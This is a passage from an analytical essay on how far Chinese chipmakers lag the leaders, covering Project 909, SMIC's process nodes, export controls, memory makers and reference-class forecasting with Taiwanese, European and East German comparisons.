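The finished plant stood almost empty because the planners had arranged for chip design, production and some of the wafer supply, but not for customers. If it had opened on time, it would have had a better process but probably still no orders. Lucent supplied the process and a library of chip designs, and trained staff. It took no stake in Huajing and made no promise to buy chips, because it wanted to sell telephone equipment to the Chinese state. Huajing had previously made simple parts for consumer electronics and was now supposed to make chips for telecommunications. Engineering professors from the Massachusetts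 Institute of Technology (MIT) who visited in January 1998 found that its engineers had no idea what to design. The company had lost 240 million yuan in 1997.

In 1998 CSMC, a Hong Kong company with ties to a Taiwanese chipmaker, rented Huajing's plant and ran it as a foundry for simple chips. It used the same machines and engineers under a handful of managers from Taiwan. According to Li and Lazonick, it was profitable within a year. Evidently the engineers had been good enough to run the process, but Huajing had lacked a business to run it for.

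### Project 909: on time, with little to learn

The government's next project avoided most of the delay. Sanford (1997), in *China's major foundry*, interviewed the president of Hua Hong, the new state company running it. The State Council had approved the project on 29 March 1996, with a budget of 9.6 billion yuan ($1.15 billion). The plan was to make 20,000 eight-inch wafers a month by the end of 1999, using a half-micrometre process. The builders had already laid foundations, but Hua Hong had not yet chosen the foreign partner that would supply the process.

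IBM and Rockwell bid, but Hua Hong chose NEC of Japan, partly because nobody knew whether Washington would let China import American machines for eight-inch wafers. Hua Hong put $500 million into the joint venture, Hua Hong NEC, and NEC put in $200 million. The minister for the electronics industry, Hu Qili, chaired Hua Hong and could spend the budget without going through the finance ministry. He kept building during the slump of 1997, and pilot production began in early 1999, less than three years after approval.

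The calculation used for Project 908 gives a rough estimate of how much this speed reduced the lag. Hua Hong NEC later moved to a 0.35-micrometre process, which was two years old in 1996. A plant that opened with that process three years after approval would have been five years behind instead of ten. Hua Hong NEC opened with an older half-micrometre process, so its actual lag was somewhat longer.

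But NEC had achieved the speed by copying the layout of one of its existing plants and staffing the new one mainly with Japanese engineers. It also had a contract to manage the plant for the first five years. Sources close to the company told Fuller that NEC trained each Chinese engineer in one narrow task and taught none of them how to combine the tasks into a working process. In 2003 a potential customer asked whether the plant could make his 0.35-micrometre chip, and learned that he would have to ask NEC's engineers in Japan. Fuller's series therefore omits the plant.

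An internal review by China's science ministry concluded that the project had produced no Chinese technology and no competitive company. It was more favorable about the training, citing 45,000 hours, or about seven working days for each of the company's 800 employees. The review also estimated that China would have needed 15 years to build such a plant alone, instead of five. It did not explain the 15-year estimate, but even a much lower one would mean that NEC had saved China time in producing chips, though not necessarily in learning how to make them.

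Hua Hong NEC made DRAM, and when prices collapsed it lost 700 million yuan in 2002, according to VerWey. (Fuller gives a loss of 80 billion yuan for 2001, but that is eight times the cost of the whole project and probably 100 times too large.) The company survived by changing its partner and becoming a foundry.

### SMIC buys experience

In 2000 the government opened the chip industry to firms of any ownership. That April, Richard Chang, who had spent 20 years at Texas Instruments, founded Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC) in Shanghai. It was a foundry modeled on TSMC, and most of its early shareholders were foreign. After it listed in New York and Hong Kong in 2004, companies linked to the Chinese state held less than 17 percent of its shares. State banks had lent it about a quarter of its funds, and it paid no income tax for five years.

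Chang solved the problem of tacit knowledge by hiring people who already had it. In August 2001 SMIC had 650 local engineers and 393 from abroad, including 240 from Taiwan and 120 from the United States. Each experienced engineer was meant to train two beginners. NEC had good reason to withhold know-how from its Chinese staff, who might one day work for a competitor, but SMIC had all its factories in China and would have gained nothing by doing the same.

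The firm bought its machines abroad and licensed processes from several chipmakers, including Toshiba and Singapore's Chartered, which each took a small stake in return. Its sales rose from $50 million in 2002 to $365 million in 2003, which made it the world's fourth-largest dedicated foundry.

TSMC had lost many engineers to SMIC and sued it for stealing trade secrets and infringing patents. SMIC settled in January 2005 for $175 million, to be paid over six years. TSMC later sued again, and Chang had to leave in 2009.

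### How far behind was SMIC?

In the same paper, VerWey describes SMIC as one to two years behind the leaders and Chinese firms as at least two generations behind. Most of this conflict disappears when we compare the years in which TSMC and SMIC began volume production at each node. Any of these dates could be off by a year, because each firm decides for itself what to call volume production.

| Node | TSMC | SMIC | Lag |
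|---|---|---|---|
| 180 nm | 1999 | 2002 | 3 years |
| 130 nm | 2001 | 2003 | 2 years |
| 90 nm | 2004 | 2006 | 2 years |
| 65 nm | 2006 | 2009 | 3 years |
| 40 nm | 2008 | 2012 | 4 years |
| 28 nm | 2011 | 2015 | 4 years |
| 14 nm (TSMC: 16 nm) | 2015 | 2019 | 4 years |

The estimated lag of "one to two years" is roughly right for 2003 to 2006, and VerWey takes it from older works on SMIC's rise. The estimate of "at least two generations" describes the whole Chinese industry in about 2018. Fuller's one-year lag at 130 nm is slightly too short, because he dates the process to 2002 but also writes that SMIC did not really reach volume production until 2003.

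Ke repeats a claim, based on SMIC's 2009 annual report, that the firm was one generation, or ten to twelve months, behind. The two figures cannot both be right, because TSMC needed two or three years for each generation.

Estimates of SMIC's lag behind TSMC also depend on when they are made. Just before SMIC started 14 nm production in 2019, its best process was 28 nm, which TSMC had been running for eight years. Afterwards, its best process was one TSMC had been running for four years. Two careful estimates made a few months apart could therefore differ by a factor of two. Li and Feng (2022), in *China's Innovative Enterprises at the Frontiers*, put SMIC at least five to seven years behind TSMC, between the four-year and eight-year figures.

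SMIC came within two years of the frontier by acquiring other firms' processes and engineers. To stay there, it had to develop new processes as fast as TSMC did, and it fell behind. SMIC took six years, from 2006 to 2012, to go from 90 nm to 40 nm, which had taken TSMC four years, so its s was about 0.7.

The economist Yin Li argues in *If Tech Transfers Didn't Build China's Chip Industry, What Did?* that a lack of money was the main obstacle. From 2005 to 2013 SMIC invested an average of $700 million a year, while TSMC's annual investment rose from $2 billion to $10 billion. In the early 2010s SMIC cut its spending further to stay profitable. Samsung had kept investing despite losses in the 1980s, but it had a conglomerate to cover them.

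### The fund of 2014

In September 2014 the Chinese government set up the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, usually called the Big Fund. It buys shares in chip companies instead of lending to them, so they do not have to pay interest while they make losses. The finance ministry held 37 percent of the fund, a state development bank 22 percent and the state tobacco company 11 percent. Government plans of 2014 and 2015 set a target, which can also be read as a forecast, of bringing the main parts of the industry to the leading international level by 2030.

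Reports of the national fund's size vary because some include money that provinces and cities raised for their own funds. The often-quoted $150 billion was a goal for the national and local funds combined. By 2017 the national fund had secured about $21 billion and the local funds over $80 billion.

SMIC and its subsidiaries received 21 billion yuan (roughly $3 billion) from the national fund between 2015 and 2018. That was more than any other company received, and about a fifth of what TSMC planned to spend on its newest factory. SMIC's investment rose to an average of $2.1 billion a year from 2015 to 2019, three times its earlier level. Li and Lazonick credit the fund with making the 14 nm process possible.

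On the dates in the table, SMIC's s rose from about 0.7 before 2012 to about 1.0 between 2012 and 2019, so the lag stopped growing but did not shrink. The fund cannot have caused all of this change, because SMIC must have done much of the work on its 28 nm process before the money arrived. The fund's effect would show most clearly as a shorter lag at the node after 14 nm, but by then American export controls had changed the conditions.

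The fund's second-largest sum, 19 billion yuan, went to Yangtze Memory, a new maker of flash memory, which stores data in phones. The fund was also meant to help Chinese companies buy foreign ones, but it achieved less there. The US government blocked attempts to acquire the American chipmakers Lattice, Micron and Western Digital.

### Was the effort wasted?

By 2019 China had been making chips for 54 years without reaching parity in volume production. In his 2005 study, Fuller blamed the way China's state banks lent money. State companies could borrow regardless of their results, so their managers had little reason to learn. He thought firms with foreign investors and ethnic Chinese managers from abroad would do better, because the investors demanded results and the managers wanted to build skills in China.

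CSMC's success with Huajing's plant and engineers is strong evidence for this. SMIC's first five years also support it, but the next ten are evidence against it. SMIC fell behind because it acted as a disciplined company should and cut investment when it could not afford more. It then needed the state's money to keep up. Tight finance seems to have helped Chinese firms learn existing processes, but hurt them once they had to keep pace with a much richer leader.

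Fuller's *Growth, Upgrading and Limited Catch-up in China's Semiconductor Industry* (2019) is more pessimistic, describing an industry that appears locked into expansion with low returns and little improvement in quality. Georgetown University's *Assessing the Effectiveness of China's Industrial Policy* summarises a later statistical study by Fuller, which found that the policies raised production but led to little technological catch-up. This fits an s of about 1. The Hoover Institution's *China's Lagging Techno-Nationalism* (2023) likewise finds that Chinese firms advanced quickly in these decades but their foreign competitors advanced faster.

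In a second 2019 paper, VerWey predicts that China's plans will fall short because the country lacks skilled people and faces intense competition. Huajing and Hua Hong did lack skilled people. That shortage explains SMIC's lag less well, since SMIC had hired hundreds of experienced engineers before the lag began to grow. Competition explains more of it, because TSMC was investing several times as much as SMIC and was also suing it.

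The abstract of *Role of Science and Technology Institutions in Limited Catch-up* offers a third explanation, which would apply to almost any latecomer. Chip technology builds on earlier technology and changes fast, the market for standard chips has no low-end segment in which to start, and Western governments restricted what China could buy. CSMC did find a low-end segment and made money there with a ten-year-old process, but this brought it no closer to the frontier. In about 2005 it was moving to 0.35 micrometres and was still roughly ten years behind.

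Fuller's comparison of two chipmakers is evidence against another popular explanation, that foreign partners were reluctant to share technology. The Dutch firm Philips helped to found both companies in the late 1980s, one in Shanghai and the other, TSMC, in Taiwan. In 1995 the Shanghai company was still selling about 85 percent of its output to Philips. Philips had shared technology with both, so its attitude can hardly explain why they fared so differently. NEC's conduct in Shanghai is well documented, but Huajing could not have used a foreign partner's technology even if the partner had shared everything.

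Li and Lazonick view the failed projects more favourably, arguing that they contributed to later successes. CSMC's turnaround at Wuxi encouraged the government to recruit Chinese engineers from abroad. Project 909 left Shanghai with infrastructure, skilled workers and officials who had experience with the industry. Fuller adds that a Taiwanese manager who first came to China through CSMC later ran Grace, a foundry established in the same year as SMIC.

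The argument is weaker for engineers. SMIC and Grace preferred new graduates to people from state companies, who they thought had picked up bad habits. The skills that took SMIC to 130 nm came largely from Taiwan and the United States, so it might have done nearly as well without Project 908. Counting how many of SMIC's first process engineers came from the earlier projects would show how much those projects contributed.

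SMIC's link to the firms that followed it is much clearer. Yangtze Memory grew out of a foundry in Wuhan that SMIC had managed, and its chief executive had been SMIC's chief operating officer. A forecast that starts from China's position in 2014 or later should therefore account for the skills SMIC had taught its staff, which no Chinese company could have taught in 1990.

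## Progress under export controls: Chinese chipmakers since 2019

SMIC began volume production at 14 nm in 2019, the same year the United States put the electronics company Huawei, later SMIC's main customer for advanced chips, on a trade blacklist. Since then Chinese chipmakers have lost access to more foreign machines, software and chips almost every year, while their government has kept paying them to catch up. Their progress shows how fast a follower can move while other governments try to slow it down, but not how long catching up takes, because they have not finished.

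### What the controls removed and what they left

- 2019: The United States blacklists Huawei, which, as Parameter reports, blocks its access to American chip tools and software. The Dutch government withholds the licence ASML needs to ship an EUV machine to China.
- 2020: SMIC joins the blacklist, and Huawei loses TSMC as its manufacturer.
- 2022: Washington restricts design software for advanced chips and, in October, the machines and American staff that Chinese factories need to make advanced logic and memory.
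- 2023 and 2024: Japan and the Netherlands begin to require licences for more machines, including ASML's better immersion DUV models.
- December 2024: Washington tightens controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked DRAM that AI chips need.
- 2025: Washington restricts a much wider range of design software, then relents within two months as part of a trade deal. Huawei stays cut off.
- April 2026: Members of Congress introduce the MATCH Act. It would ban sales of immersion DUV machines to five Chinese chipmakers and the servicing of those they already have. It was still a bill that summer.

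Chinese factories kept the machines they had already installed and could still buy older models. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* reports that China spent a record $49.5 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, two years after the October 2022 rules. China accounted for 41 percent of ASML's system sales in 2024, 33 percent in 2025 and 20 percent in 2026. Chinese fabs have prepared for a ban on servicing by using independent engineers and grey-market parts to keep older ASML machines running.

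Chinese firms could draw on people with foreign experience. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's decade-long semiconductor push* describes Chinese toolmakers hiring engineers from the leading foreign suppliers and taking apart those suppliers' machines. China bought most of its machines openly. The Soviet Union also had thousands of Western machines, but few came with the maker's engineers to install them.

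### Printing 7 nm patterns without EUV

SMIC reached 7 nm the same way TSMC had, by multipatterning with DUV light. One form of multipatterning splits a pattern between several exposures. Another, called self-aligned patterning, gets more lines out of a single exposure. The fab prints a row of ridges, coats them with a thin film and etches the film off everything except the ridges' sides. It then removes the ridges, leaving two thin walls of film where each one stood. These walls serve as a mask for lines twice as close together as the ridges were. Doing this twice gives four lines per ridge.

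For *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) took apart a Huawei phone processor that SMIC had made with its newest process, N+3. They infer that SMIC printed ridges 128 nm apart and quadrupled their number to get transistor parts 32 nm apart. They also took apart a chip made with N6, TSMC's improved 7 nm process, which uses some EUV. The two processes have similar transistor densities, 113 million per square millimetre for SMIC and 108 million for TSMC. But SMIC's finest wires are 32.5 nm apart and need quadruple patterning, while those on TSMC's chip are about 40 nm apart and need only double patterning.

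This extra processing adds errors. The thin walls form closed loops, so the fab has to cut them with further exposures that line up with the pattern underneath. ASML's best immersion machines align to within 2.5 nm. Two exposures that are off by that much in opposite directions end up 5 nm apart, a quarter of the width of a 20 nm wire. Unevenness in the film also carries over into the wires, and the narrowest ones in N+3 alternate between about 21.5 and 24 nm.

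Suppose a process has 1,000 steps and each spoils three chips in 10,000. About 74 percent of the chips survive (0.9997^1000). Multipatterning adds steps that are among the most exacting. If it adds 300 and each spoils 20 chips in 10,000, the yield falls to 41 percent (0.74 × 0.998^300). If the added steps were as reliable as the rest, the yield would be 68 percent, which most factories could tolerate. At a 41 percent yield, if the cost of a wafer also rises 30 percent, in proportion to the number of steps, each working chip costs about 2.4 times as much as before.

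In this invented example, the yield loss comes mostly from the difficulty of the added steps and only slightly from their number. A fab can therefore recover much of the lost yield by refining those steps on the machines it already has.

### How far behind SMIC is

The first known SMIC 7 nm chip was found in 2022 in a Bitcoin mining machine. Abt, in *SMIC's Next Generation Process*, called it a big jump from 14 nm and expected SMIC's output to be very limited. TSMC had begun 7 nm production in 2018, and SMIC must have made its chip before anyone found it, so SMIC's first product lagged TSMC's by at most about four years. SMIC began volume production for a Huawei phone in late 2023, five years after TSMC. Huawei has since shipped over 100 million products with its Kirin processors, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Announces 100 Million Shipments for Products With its Kirin Chips*.

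SMIC's N+3 process followed in late 2025, in Huawei's Kirin 9030. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) measured the chip and found the process much less dense than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung, although some observers had guessed that it was a 5 nm chip. N+3 therefore falls between the levels TSMC reached in 2018 and 2020, which puts SMIC five to seven years behind. Huawei's flagship phone chip of 2020, which TSMC made at 5 nm, used a denser process than the Kirin 9030 does.

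In 2019 SMIC was at the level TSMC had reached in 2015. Over the next six years it covered three to five years of TSMC's progress, or about 0.5 to 0.8 years of progress per year. Between 2012 and 2019 that rate had been about 1.0. If SMIC had kept up the earlier pace, it would still be four years behind, so by this estimate the controls have delayed it by about one to three years so far. The true delay may be shorter, because SMIC might have slowed down anyway as the work got harder. It may also be longer, because Huawei's orders and the state's money would probably have sped SMIC up if it had been free to buy EUV machines.

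Evidence on yield is second-hand. Wccftech's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC’s Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%* passes on a bank's estimate that 30 percent of the AI chips SMIC makes for Huawei would work by the end of 2025. For Cambricon, another Chinese designer of AI chips, Tom's Hardware puts the share that meets the specification at about one in five. These figures are low partly because AI chips are large, and a large chip is more likely to contain a defect. If defects fall at random, the yield is

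Y = e^(−D × A),

where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the chip's area. The research group Epoch AI gives the area of each processor die in Huawei's leading AI chip of 2025 as about 665 mm². A yield of 30 percent at that size implies about 0.18 defects per square centimetre. At the same defect rate, 78 percent of phone processors of 140 mm² would work.

SMIC could thus be making phone chips at a respectable yield while discarding most of its AI chips. Huawei seems to have concluded the same, since it cut the dies in its 2026 AI chip to about 400 mm², a size at which the formula gives a yield of 48 percent. These yields can't be converted into a lag in years without TSMC's yields on chips of the same size at a known date.

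Estimates of China's advanced chip output differ. Design & Reuse's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) relays a report that China makes fewer than 20,000 wafers of 7 nm and 5 nm chips, presumably a month, and wants to reach 100,000 within one to two years. Analysts cited by 3DTested expected SMIC alone to have capacity for 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025. The SMIC figure may include 14 nm lines, and it measures capacity rather than output.

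SMIC is also no longer the only Chinese firm at this level. Ahmad and Wagner report that the government directed SMIC to license its 7 nm processes to the Hua Hong group. Hua Hong has reportedly started production and should reach several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*.

### The evidence on 5 nm

No SMIC chip that has been taken apart has been found to be 5 nm. Ahmad and Wagner calculate that a further process, N+4, could match the density of TSMC's 5 nm. SMIC would have to shrink its circuit cells and probably use quadruple patterning for two more layers of wiring. Ahmad and Wagner consider each change plausible but expect making them together to be harder than the step to N+3. Epoch AI thinks Huawei will probably use N+4 for an AI chip due in late 2028. That would be eight years after TSMC's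 5 nm, or perhaps seven if N+4 is used in a phone chip first, as N+3 was.

Huawei is also stacking circuits to raise density. Its Kirin 9050 Pro, released in September 2026, has two layers of circuits. Huawei claims this fits in more transistors without a finer process (TechNode, 2026). Stacking may improve its phones, but it does not reduce SMIC's lag, because the leaders can stack their denser circuits too. Ahmad and Wagner calculate that, by Huawei's way of counting, a 2026 AMD chip would have 460 million transistors per square millimetre, compared with the 295 million Huawei plans for 2031.

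### Flash, DRAM and high-bandwidth memory

Yangtze Memory (YMTC) had barely begun selling flash memory in 2019. By the second quarter of 2026 it had 16.5 percent of global shipments, behind only Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea, according to Kwon (2026), in *中 YMTC, IPO로 삼성·SK 추격 가속…낸드 출하량 세계 3위*. It ranked fifth by revenue because it sells fewer of the expensive drives that data centres use. Wang (2026), in *YMTC targets global NAND lead by 2027*, reports that the company wants to be the largest supplier by the end of 2027.

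Flash makers compare their technology by how many layers of memory cells a chip has. AsiaAI.FYI's *YMTC Prepares Shanghai IPO for AI NAND Pivot* (2026) puts YMTC at 267 layers. The leaders passed that number in 2024, so YMTC is at most about two years behind by this measure. A layer count is a loose guide, like a node name, because it does not show how much data each layer holds.

CXMT, China's main DRAM maker, also started selling in about 2019 and now has 10 percent of world DRAM revenue (Popa 2026, *CXMT to start AI memory production*). The Huawei phones that Ahmad and Wagner took apart contained both CXMT and Samsung memory, so the two companies' technology can be compared directly. The CXMT chips, packaged in November 2025, were about as dense as the 1z generation of DRAM, for which Samsung announced its first chips in 2019. The Samsung chips belonged to the next generation, which Samsung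 had sold in volume since 2022. CXMT was therefore between three and six years behind.

High-bandwidth memory is a newer product for CXMT. SK Hynix began volume production of one type, HBM3E, in 2024. CXMT started trial production of it in August 2026, has sent samples to Chinese designers of AI chips, and expects limited production by the end of the year. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* suggests mass production in 2027. These dates put CXMT two to three years behind, but they understate the gap. One of Reuters's sources said that CXMT's samples performed more like the previous generation, HBM3.

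Only 20 to 30 percent of CXMT's HBM3E stacks work, compared with about 70 percent at SK Hynix. HardverFokusz.hu's *2026 végén indul a CXMT HBM3E tömeggyártása* (2026) breaks CXMT's figure down into a yield of 30 percent in making the chips and apparently 70 percent in stacking and packaging them, which multiply to 21 percent. Each stack has eight layers, so a stacking yield of 70 percent means that CXMT attaches about 96 percent of layers successfully. If the breakdown is right, CXMT loses far more in making the memory chips than in stacking them, although stacking distinguishes HBM from ordinary DRAM.

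| Product | Position in 2019 | Latest level | Lag | Volume | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic (SMIC) | 4 years behind | between TSMC's 7 nm and 5 nm | 5–7 years | 5.3% of world foundry revenue in 2025, mostly from older processes | perhaps 20–30% on large AI chips |
| DRAM (CXMT) | new entrant | 1z generation | 3–6 years | 10% of world revenue | no reliable figure |
| HBM (CXMT) | none | HBM3E | 2–3 years, more by performance | trial production | 20–30%, against about 70% at SK Hynix |
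| Flash (YMTC) | new entrant | 267 layers | up to about 2 years | 16.5% of world shipments | no reliable figure |

### Why memory has moved faster, and whether this repeats Korea

YMTC, which makes flash, is closer to the leaders in its market than CXMT, which makes DRAM, is in its own. This suggests that the main reason for China's progress is not the one that helped Korea, that memory is a standard product with a predictable next generation. Buyers treat both flash and DRAM as commodities, so that advantage should have helped the two advance about equally.

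The machines each product needs explain the difference better. DRAM makers still have to print very fine patterns, and the leaders now use EUV for some layers. Flash makers get more capacity by adding layers, so they depend less on fine printing and more on depositing films and etching deep, narrow holes through them. YMTC also makes memory cells and their control circuits on separate wafers, then bonds the wafers together. Kwon reports that this bonding has let YMTC add layers with the machines it already had. Export controls therefore hurt flash least, DRAM more, and logic most. But two memory firms are a small sample, and YMTC may have better engineers or managers.

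China's rise in market share resembles Korea's. In both cases, newcomers kept building factories while they were well behind, and a shortage then brought them customers. American trade policy contributed to both shortages. The 1986 agreement with Japan kept memory prices up when Samsung most needed money. The 2024 controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) have left Chinese designers of AI chips short of it. Popa reports that they pay several times the normal price through unofficial channels. With memory this scarce, a manufacturer with a yield of 20 percent can find buyers.

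Chinese memory chipmakers have not closed their technical lag as quickly as Korean firms did. Korea's lag fell from four years to zero in the eight years after its first 64K chips. CXMT is seven years into selling DRAM and was still at least three years behind in late 2025. Korean firms could buy the best machines on the open market, while CXMT can't buy the ones its rivals use for their newest chips. YMTC has come closer to the Korean record, but it makes NAND flash, the product for which those machines matter least.

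### Chinese tools for etching and deposition

Chinese toolmakers supplied 35 percent of the equipment that Chinese fabs bought in 2025, up from about 10 percent three years earlier and above the government's target of 30 percent. Tom's Hardware puts their share at over 40 percent each for etching and thin-film deposition, 25 percent for measuring equipment and 18 percent for lithography, mostly older types. It calls the best Chinese machines for cleaning, deposition and etching world-class.

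Naura, the largest Chinese toolmaker, had revenue of 27 billion yuan (about $4 billion) in the first nine months of 2025, more than four times as much as in all of 2020. It is now the world's fifth-largest chip equipment maker. AMEC, which specialises in etching, grew by more than 30 percent in 2025. SiCarrier, which has links to Huawei, showed about 30 machines at a trade fair in March 2025, three months after the United States blacklisted it.

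People who run the industry are less impressed. In March 2026 the heads of YMTC and Naura, a co-founder of SMIC and the head of a design software firm called China's toolmakers "small, fragmented, and weak". They wanted the government to merge the toolmakers, so they had a reason to sound pessimistic. But YMTC and SMIC are also customers of the toolmakers, so they know how well the machines work.

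### Did the controls speed China up?

Many people in the Chinese industry think the controls helped it by forcing chipmakers to buy from domestic suppliers. A new toolmaker needs a factory that will run its machines and report what goes wrong, as Nikon had in the 1970s. While SMIC could buy proven machines from abroad, it had little reason to risk its yield on Chinese ones. Domestic suppliers' share more than tripled in the three years after the October 2022 rules, which fits this view. The effect is clearer still with Huawei, which could get 5 nm chips from TSMC until 2020 and so was unlikely to give SMIC its best designs. After that it had no choice, and SMIC gained a large customer willing to accept high costs.

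Some of the switch to Chinese equipment would probably have happened without export controls. The government was aiming for 70 percent self-sufficiency in chips well before the controls, and its Big Fund had turned to equipment in 2019. Since the end of 2025, the government has also required chipmakers to buy at least half of the equipment for new capacity from Chinese suppliers. Factories that make 28 nm and older chips could still buy most foreign machines. If they switched to Chinese tools as quickly as the advanced factories did, then subsidies, government orders or fear of future controls explain the change better than loss of access.

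SMIC's financial results are weak evidence for or against progress under export controls. *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles* (Ma, 2026) reports record quarterly revenue of $3.19 billion, 91 percent of it from China, and cites observers who call the shift to domestic chips irreversible. But an analyst quoted in Global Times' *Chinese chip giant SMIC's Q2 net profit jumps nearly 262%* (2026) says the AI boom mainly brings SMIC orders for supporting chips at 28 nm and above.

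Sceptics reply that China's progress still depends on foreign machines. According to Tom's Hardware, China makes all its advanced chips, including those on N+3, with ASML machines already in its factories. Chinese-built lithography machines are only now reaching factories for testing. An earlier Tom's Hardware article argued that China's chip industry could no longer advance, however much money was spent. Hua Hong's reported start at 7 nm weakens that claim, because the article had described the firm as unable to make the type of transistor that 7 nm requires. But Hua Hong seems to have advanced by using SMIC's process, so its progress does not show that China can do without imported lithography machines.

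The 35 percent figure can also mislead because it measures spending. A factory that buys 70 percent of its machines from domestic suppliers still cannot make chips if the rest stop working. A ban on servicing foreign machines would test this dependence. If SMIC's output of 7 nm chips held steady for two or three years without ASML's engineers and parts, the sceptics would be wrong about how fragile production is. If output fell within months, the rise of Naura and AMEC would have done little to protect it.

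YMTC's next factory will provide evidence sooner. *YMTC targets up to 70% Chinese tools for new NAND fab* (Wang, 2026) reports that the company wants to buy up to 70 percent of the factory's equipment from Chinese suppliers, far more than in its existing plants. *China's YMTC targets 70% domestic chipmaking tools* (Li, 2026) reports that YMTC's most advanced flash still depends on foreign equipment. If the new factory matches the yields of the older ones, Chinese machines can replace foreign ones in most steps of flash production. The machines YMTC still imports for the new factory will show which steps Chinese suppliers can't yet equip.

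## What estimate the past cases support

China's effort is unfinished, so a forecast for China or any other determined state has to draw on other countries' efforts. Reference-class forecasting is a standard way to do this. The forecaster first looks at how similar cases turned out, setting aside most details of the present case, and then adjusts for what is different about it.

### From past cases to a forecast

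Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, retells how the psychologist Daniel Kahneman worked on a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. The members each wrote down an estimate of how long the work would take, and the estimates ranged from 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's expert how long similar teams had needed. He recalled that about 40 percent had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. Kahneman's team continued and finished eight years later.

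The expert had known these figures all along but had not used them in his own estimate. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, describe this as a strong tendency to treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past. The remedy comes from Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, who propose five steps:

1. Choose a class of past cases that resemble the present one and whose outcomes are known.
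2. Find the distribution of those outcomes, meaning the average and the spread.
3. Make an intuitive estimate from the details of the present case.
4. Judge how well such estimates have predicted outcomes before, as a correlation ρ between 0 (useless) and 1 (perfect).
5. Move the intuitive estimate towards the class average:

forecast = class average + ρ × (intuitive estimate − class average).

In their example, a publisher expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, while similar books sell 4,000 on average. If ρ is 0.6, the forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies. If ρ were zero, the forecast would be 4,000, however good the manuscript looked.

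Details also narrow the range of likely outcomes less than people expect. Under standard assumptions, the range for a single case is √(1 − ρ²) times as wide as the range for the class. A ρ of 0.4 makes it only 8 percent narrower. People who gave ranges they were 98 percent sure of were typically wrong more than a quarter of the time.

Flyvbjerg applied the method to transport projects, where new railways had carried, on average, about half the passengers forecast. He blames both optimism and planners who understate costs to get their projects approved. Officials and companies seeking subsidies for chip programmes have the same motive.

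He had data on many projects, most of which used familiar technology. He concedes that a suitable class is harder to find for a new technology, and that the method can miss unprecedented outcomes. Kahneman said in McKinsey Quarterly that the accuracy of the expert's figures in his own case was a fluke, and claimed only that a well-chosen class shows roughly where the answer lies. With fewer than ten cases in chipmaking, it would be unwise to expect more.

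### One effort, many classes

China's present push to catch up in chips can be compared with other state-backed chip efforts, efforts under an embargo, Chinese industrial programmes, or attempts to match an American technology with military uses. The last group includes the Soviet atomic bomb, tested in 1949, four years after the American one. A forecaster who started from the bomb would expect China to catch up quickly, while one who started from Soviet chips would expect it to take a very long time.

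Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that all the main theories of probability have a version of it, though it is often treated as a flaw only in the theory that a probability is a frequency within a class. A forecaster therefore can't escape the problem by calling a forecast a personal degree of belief.

Kahneman and Tversky treat the choice of reference class as a trade-off. A broad class has enough cases to show the spread of outcomes, but many of them may have little in common with the present case. The cases in a narrow class are more similar, but there may be so few that the next outcome falls outside their range. The atomic bomb is easy to reject as a comparison because it was a fixed target and a state needs only a few bombs. Deciding whether memory and logic chips belong in the same class is much harder,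 as is deciding whether an effort with free access to foreign machines can help predict the outcome of one without it.

They also suggest forecasting a quantity that is easier to compare across cases. Development costs, for instance, differ enormously between projects, but percentage overruns differ less. For chips, the pace s may be easier to compare than the total number of years, because cases start with different lags. With an s of 1.5, South Korea closed a four-year lag in eight years. At the same pace, closing a six-year lag would take 12 years.

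### Taiwan

Japan and South Korea, the usual examples of countries that caught up, did so quickly and in memory chips. Taiwan caught up in logic chips and took much longer. Foreign firms opened assembly plants in both Taiwan and South Korea in the 1960s. In 1974 Taiwan's government set up an electronics research organisation, ERSO, which licensed a chipmaking process from the American company RCA in 1976. RCA trained several dozen ERSO engineers in the United States, and a pilot plant opened in Taiwan in 1977. The process was well behind the leaders', but the plant's yields soon exceeded RCA's.

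ERSO's work led to a first commercial chipmaker, UMC, in 1980 and to TSMC in 1987. The government provided almost half of TSMC's capital. TSMC began at least two generations behind and made only chips that other firms had designed, so it didn't have to compete with Intel on processor design.

TSMC caught up with Intel in either 2001 or 2018. Both firms introduced 130 nm processes in 2001, though Intel's transistors were faster, and Intel later pulled ahead by about three years. In 2018 TSMC began volume production at 7 nm before Intel did so with its comparable process, and TSMC stayed ahead. Taiwan therefore took either 25 or 42 years to catch up, counting from the RCA licence.

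### The Siemens–Philips Megaproject

In 1984 Siemens of West Germany and Philips of the Netherlands agreed to try to catch up with Japan in memory chips, with several hundred million marks from their governments. Siemens was to develop a 4-megabit DRAM and Philips a 1-megabit static memory chip. Both companies were rich, had made chips for about two decades and could buy any machine they wanted.

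Siemens could not wait for its own technology, so it licensed a 1M DRAM from Toshiba in 1985. It had its own 4M chip in production by about 1990, perhaps a year behind the leaders, but made little money from it. In 1990 Siemens joined IBM to develop the 64M generation because it could no longer bear the cost alone. Philips gave up its static memory chip the same year.

The Megaproject nearly succeeded if judged only by its date of first production. Siemens had money, licences and open access to machines in the same years and for the same product as Korea, which is reason to doubt that these factors explain Korea's rise.

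### East Germany's megabit chip

East Germany began research on integrated circuits in Dresden in 1961, and its ruling party decided on a major push in 1977. Like the Soviet Union, it was subject to the embargo. Its foreign trade officials and secret police bought Western equipment through front companies.

In September 1988, East German chipmakers presented the country's leader, Erich Honecker, with a sample of a 1-megabit memory chip. American and Japanese firms had presented their first samples in 1984 and 1985, so East Germany was three to four years behind. But leading firms had been producing the chip in volume since about 1986, and East Germany made only tens of thousands before it ceased to exist in October 1990.

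### Rapidus

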